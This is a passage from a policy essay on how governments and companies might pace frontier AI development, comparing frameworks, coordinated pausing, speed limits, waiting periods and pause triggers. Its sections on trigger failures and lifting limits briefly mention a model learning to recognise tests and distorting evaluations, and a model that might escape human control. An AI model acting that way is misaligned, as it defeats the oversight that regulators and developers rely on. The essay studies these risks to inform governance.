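If future generations count, extinction is so bad that L is far larger than C for almost any delay, and the threshold falls nearly to zero. If America would permanently lose its lead by slowing down, as Bessent fears, C is much larger than the value of some delayed medicines. L also depends on whether slowing down works. If it would prevent the catastrophe only a quarter of the time, the expected loss from a missed slowdown is a quarter as large, and the threshold rises from 5% to 17%. If a slowdown made a catastrophe more likely by putting a more reckless developer in front, no probability of danger would justify it.

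Irreversibility also matters for reasons beyond making L large. A government can end a needless slowdown, so it can take a small step, learn from it and decide again. Suppose the probability of danger is 2%, which is too low to justify a full slowdown when L is 20 times C. A short halt that cost a tenth as much and revealed whether the danger was real would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%. Few halts would settle the question so clearly, and a government that gives up a lead over China may not regain it. Still, a government that expects to learn more should accept small, reversible costs even when the probability of danger is too low to justify large ones.

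This arithmetic doesn't cover what a slowdown would consist of. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try pacing soon, because of either fast progress or repeated incidents. He warns that if nobody works out the mechanisms now, policymakers will turn to a flawed one later. A usable rule has to specify what triggers it, what happens next, who decides and how it ends.

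### Promises made in advance

Companies wrote the earliest rules of this kind. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve of them published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from AI. The central idea is the if-then commitment, which pairs a level of danger with a level of protection. A company might promise that if a model can take over a simulated corporate network unaided, nobody will use it internally until monitors catch 99% of planted misbehaviour. If the company can't reach that level of protection, it pauses. The advantage is that people choose both levels before there is a valuable model to approve.

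Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Most companies could have done much better by copying their peers, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

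The pause conditions were among the vaguest parts. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as halting development, and didn't make clear who would make the final decision or could veto it. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let standards slip across the whole industry.

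Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, and a company may behave better than its documents require. OpenAI, for example, paused twice in 2026. Some of the wording has since become more precise, such as Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in the speed of progress. But vague wording matters more now that California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, because a company that promised only to consider a pause can comply without pausing.

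### When one company's test stops the others

A company that keeps a stricter promise may simply fall behind. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way for all the leading developers to stop together when any one of them finds something dangerous. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
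2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and similar models, stops releasing them, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. The developer, or an auditor who works with several companies, notifies the other developers, who also pause work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
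5. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing, which differ in what makes companies comply: public pressure, an agreement among developers, contracts with a shared auditor, or the law. The agreement and the auditor contracts could violate antitrust law, although having a third party pass on the warnings might reduce that risk. Alaga and Schuett also cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

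The scheme gives companies more reason to look for danger. If each company promises only to stop itself, one that tests its model thoroughly risks stopping alone, so it has a reason to test badly. If its rivals must stop too, a company that fails a test loses less ground to them. It still has some reason to test badly, because stopping loses it revenue, and a rival whose model doesn't count as similar can keep going and catch up.

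Much therefore depends on what "similar" means, but Alaga and Schuett leave that open, along with how bad a result must be. They want a high threshold because the response is so intrusive, but a high threshold lets more dangerous models through. When OpenAI stopped some of its training in August 2026, no agreement of this kind bound its competitors, and a government would have had to settle both definitions before writing such an agreement into law.

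### A speed limit that adapts

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) examines whether a regulator needs a trigger at all. It models a company scaling up a technology that may prove beneficial or harmful. People learn about the technology by scaling it up and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. Scaling up is irreversible, and waiting delays the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gains more from success or suffers less from harm than society does.

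Suppose society would gain 10 if the technology is good and lose 20 if it is harmful, while the company would gain 10 or lose 5. Society should stop once the chance of harm exceeds a third, but the company would carry on until it exceeded two thirds. The regulator can't simply ask the company what it knows, because the company would want to hide the risk whenever the chance of harm was between a third and two thirds.

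The adaptive speed limit deals with this by capping how far the technology may advance by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The company pays nothing while it stays below the cap. As new evidence arrives, the regulator raises the cap quickly, slowly or not at all.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however its interests differ from society's in the way described. The worst case is a company that knows nothing the regulator doesn't, and the regulator then can't do better than its own preferred path. If a company knows more and chooses to go slower than the cap, it has seen a reason for caution that should worry society too, since the company tolerates more risk than society does. In the example, a company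 that stops voluntarily must think the chance of harm is above two thirds.

They also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway. This matters for AI because a company can ignore a threat if it expects the government to back down.

The model has one developer and no foreign rival, so it leaves out the main argument against slowing AI. It also assumes that the regulator can measure how far the technology has advanced and enforce the cap perfectly. The proof supports a type of rule but doesn't give the level of the cap. To set that level, a regulator would still need a probability of harm and a view of the costs, and people dispute both just as much here as in the simple formula.

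### A draft law with a waiting period

The outline that Amodei published in November 2026 combines a speed limit with triggers. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and it has five principles, which Parekh summarises:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed private testers must test the models, and can block both releases and internal training.
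3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like that of employees.
4. A much more capable model has to wait before anyone uses it to improve its successors.
5. The law blocks training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match.

Federal law would set a minimum, and states could mostly go further, an approach Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. For the fifth principle, Amodei suggests that Congress could empower a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to judge when a pause is warranted, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He prefers blocking unsafe models to capping computing power because a blocked company can resume by making its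 model safer. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a law, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may respond coldly.

The waiting period is the most original part. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations, so a law against AI improving AI would forbid much harmless work. But a model could also build its successor, and that model the next, without any human understanding how. His wait of 60 to 90 days would separate these cases, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

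Anthropic calls its own 14-day wait an experiment. Safety and security researchers can use a new model immediately, as Parekh notes, so the rule gives them a short head start.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to estimate how much the rule would slow development. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If the new AI model would make them twice as fast as they would be without AI, and the old one 1.8 times as fast, waiting 60 days for the new one sets them back six days.

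The wait would matter more in the situation that frightens people most, where each AI model can quickly build a much better successor. Suppose this took ten days, and the model before it could not build the same successor. Six generations would take 60 days without the rule, and 420 days if each model had to wait 60 days before starting on the next. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's comparison with a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. The comparison is fair on these assumptions, but it fits less well while older models remain useful.

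The rule also needs to define "much more capable." If the term meant a gain of five points on a capability index over the previous model, a company could train a model four points better, use it at once to build one that was four points better still, and never wait. Regulators could prevent this by measuring each gain from the last model that had completed its wait.

### What the critics say about the outline

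Häggström's complaint that 14 days is absurdly short is partly about who has to move first. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everybody, and Häggström objects that Anthropic won't accept that much without guarantees that its competitors will do the same. By Gould and Bostock's figures, the longer wait would delay Anthropic by 89 more days by the time of superintelligence. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so 89 days could be its whole lead. But most of this delay presumably comes later, when new models speed up research the most, so Anthropic could probably adopt 60 days now with little more delay than it already accepts, and reconsider if nobody followed.

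Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that the outline depends on the belief that well-run companies using moderate caution can make the risks very small, which Amodei asserts without really arguing for. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that the best current practice is anywhere near enough for superintelligence. He also points out that Anthropic, by racing to set an example, pushes its rivals to race faster.

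The last point is about Anthropic's strategy and doesn't affect the proposed law, which wouldn't need companies to inspire one another. The doubt about safeguards does affect the fifth principle, because someone has to decide which safeguards match a given level of capability. If none yet exist for a superintelligent system, the principle would block such systems until researchers invented some, which could take many years. Depending on how strict the regulator is, Amodei's outline could therefore lead to something close to the pause he opposes or to the approval of nearly everything.

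### Standing limits and triggers

A trigger does nothing until someone has detected a danger, confirmed it and won the argument that a signpost has appeared. A standing limit is already in force, so it avoids most of the response lag that makes late triggers useless. But it also burdens everyone in years when there is nothing to fear, which is tolerable only if the limit is fairly mild.

The rules compare as follows:

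| Rule | What sets it off | What follows | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | A model reaches a level the company chose | Stronger safeguards, possibly a pause | The company | The company is satisfied |
| Coordinated pausing | Any developer's model fails a danger test | All developers pause work on similar models | Developers, an auditor or a regulator | Developers reach agreed safety thresholds |
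| Adaptive speed limit | Nothing, since it always applies | A cap on how far capability may advance | A regulator | The cap rises as evidence improves |
| Waiting period | A developer trains a much more capable model | 60 to 90 days before it can help improve successors | The law, with an agency able to extend it | Automatically |
| Capability threshold | A model passes a level without matching safeguards | No training or deployment | An agency | Safeguards catch up |

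Some triggers work well. American stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, as it did four times in March 2020. Everyone can see the index, the response is automatic, and the halt is too short for anyone to gain much by fighting it. No comparable public number tracks the danger from AI, so a trigger for a severe response will involve judgement. A government can make that judgement easier by keeping a mild limit in force and using signposts to decide when to tighten it. Amodei's waiting period allows this, because an agency could lengthen the wait as AI took over more of the research.

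### How triggers fail

A company that wants to stay below a threshold can manipulate the measurement without reducing the danger. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. An AI company could make a model's training loss look worse, as Kaplan warned, test the model with too small a budget, or skip the test altogether. Regulators can choose the tests and their timing, and treat a missing result as a failed one. They have a harder problem than Volkswagen's regulators did, because a model may learn to recognise a test without anyone at the company intending it.

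Thresholds also tend to move once someone reaches them. Congress has raised, extended or redefined the limit on federal debt more than 70 times since 1960. Stelling and colleagues found that some AI companies had weakened their commitments when revising their frameworks, without clear justification. Sometimes a change is right because the old threshold measured the wrong thing. Outsiders can judge this more easily if the company must publish its reasons. A law could also apply any looser threshold only to models whose training starts at least six months after the change. It also helps to choose a response that officials will be willing to carry out. Threatening to halt the whole industry for two years gives everyone a reason to argue that the threshold hasn't quite been crossed.

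The developer may also control the evidence, as when Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of what METR found informative. Even a compulsory test can fail in this way if the developer benefits from delay. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework in which a federal centre must evaluate each model before release but can't block it, and developers can release the model anyway if the centre misses a deadline. A company could then release its model before the evaluation is finished by handing over information slowly.

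Reversing the default, so that a model waits until the evaluators finish, would remove that advantage and give companies a reason to want well-staffed evaluators. The institute counts roughly five frontier developers. If each trained a new model every two months and an evaluation took a team six weeks, four teams could keep up. Four teams would be a small expense for a government, although finding enough qualified people may be hard.

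### Who should judge

Karpf objects to leaving any of this to the industry. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors and backs them with heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If companies match their own salaries, evaluators will depend on the people they are judging, but if evaluators earn a fifth as much as the engineers they work beside, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He thinks the arrangement resembles Arthur Andersen's role as auditor of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Andersen had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

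METR's work at Anthropic avoided part of this problem, since Anthropic didn't pay for it. CyberScoop reports that the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have embedded evaluators there too. But Anthropic invited all three, and a company can withdraw an invitation. Karpf was writing in September about a voluntary commitment. Amodei's November outline meets much of his objection, because government agencies would run the tests or license the testers, and could block a model.

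Official supervisors can fail as well. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, who had seen many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them in time. Employee-like access would help evaluators find a danger, but someone would still have to stop the work.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that people lose control of AI by delegating it one decision at a time, until nobody is in a position to refuse. The paper proposes that every company state publicly who inside it can stop a system, who outside it checks the decision and with what power, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when the company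 needed it in September, which shows why the paper insists on a test.

One proposal would require a named person to sign each important decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents follow, before it takes effect. The record would include who objected and how the decision-maker replied. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary without the objectors' names. Companies would also publish how long they take to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If a company builds a model every 60 days and each check takes 90, it will have built six models after 360 days but checked only four.

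Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for publication at first, since a single company can do that without slowing down or revealing technical secrets. They would follow it with a contract that lets an outsider stop a system, and then with a law. Publication could expose a company where nobody has the authority to say no. It would do much less when the named decision-maker is confident and wrong, and holding that person accountable afterwards does little good if the mistake kills everyone. The clocks seem more useful for pacing. A government could forbid a company to train its next model until someone had finished checking the last one, which would slow development only when checking fell behind.

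The work of judging can also be divided among several bodies, which makes it harder for a company to sway the outcome by winning over one of them. Evaluators are best placed to say what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. How much risk to accept is a question of values, so in a democracy it belongs to the legislature, which can set the threshold and the response in advance. An agency can then apply them, and a court can check that it has done so fairly.

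### One signpost or several

Combining signposts can reduce both kinds of mistake. Suppose a government has three, each of which appears in 80% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones, independently of the others. The prior probability of danger is again 5%, and a missed slowdown is 20 times as bad as a needless one. The last column gives the average cost of mistakes, counting a needless slowdown as 1:

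| Slow down when | Dangers caught | False alarms in harmless cases | Chance the danger is real | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen signpost appears | 80% | 10% | 30% | 0.30 |
| Either of two appears | 96% | 19% | 21% | 0.22 |
| Both of two appear | 64% | 1% | 77% | 0.37 |
| At least two of three appear | 90% | 3% | 63% | 0.13 |

Never slowing down would have an expected loss of 1.00 and always slowing down 0.95, so using even one signpost of this quality is a large improvement. The best rule in the table is to slow down when at least two of three signposts are met, because it catches more dangers than a single signpost and raises fewer false alarms. If a missed slowdown were only five times as bad as a needless one, this rule would still be best, but with two signposts, requiring both would be better than acting on either one.

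Real signposts aren't independent. A company's figures for AI-led research and its internal test scores come from the same people, and a model that detects when it is being tested could distort several results at once. If three signposts always appeared together, the second and third would add no information. A government should therefore look for measures that fail for different reasons, such as chip counts from outside inspectors, capability results from embedded evaluators, and incident reports from victims as well as developers.

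A rule can also attach different responses to different amounts of evidence. Meeting one signpost might lengthen the waiting period from 60 days to 120, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and meeting two might halt training above a certain capability. This also reduces the temptation to dispute each threshold, since less depends on any one of them.

### How a limit should end

The conditions for lifting a limit on AI development must depend on whether protections work, such as whether monitors catch planted misbehaviour and shutdowns succeed in surprise drills. A government can lift a limit triggered by a fall in share prices once prices recover, but AI capabilities don't go away, because developers still know how to build the models. If AI has doubled the speed of research, a pause won't make it any less able to do so afterwards.

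The Federal Aviation Administration was late to ground the 737 MAX, but it then handled the aircraft in roughly this way. It kept the planes on the ground for 20 months, and let each one fly again only when its owner had installed new flight-control software and the pilots had retrained. The agency could set those conditions because it knew what had caused the crashes. AI researchers often can't say what would fix a model's behaviour, so a condition that sounds reasonable might take a decade to meet or never be met.

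An expiry date prevents a limit from lasting by default, but it also lets a company wait for the limit to end without fixing anything. One compromise is to make the limit expire unless the agency shows, say every six months, that the protections still fall short. The law has to specify what happens if the evaluators can't tell whether they do. A mild limit could reasonably expire. For a model that might escape human control, the harms compared at the start of this section favour keeping the limit, provided that a missed danger is many times worse than more delay.

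Lifting the limit in steps makes a mistake easier to correct. A company could first train a slightly stronger model, then use it for safety research under full monitoring, and only later let it help build a successor. If the monitors failed at any step, the company would go back to the last model they had monitored successfully.
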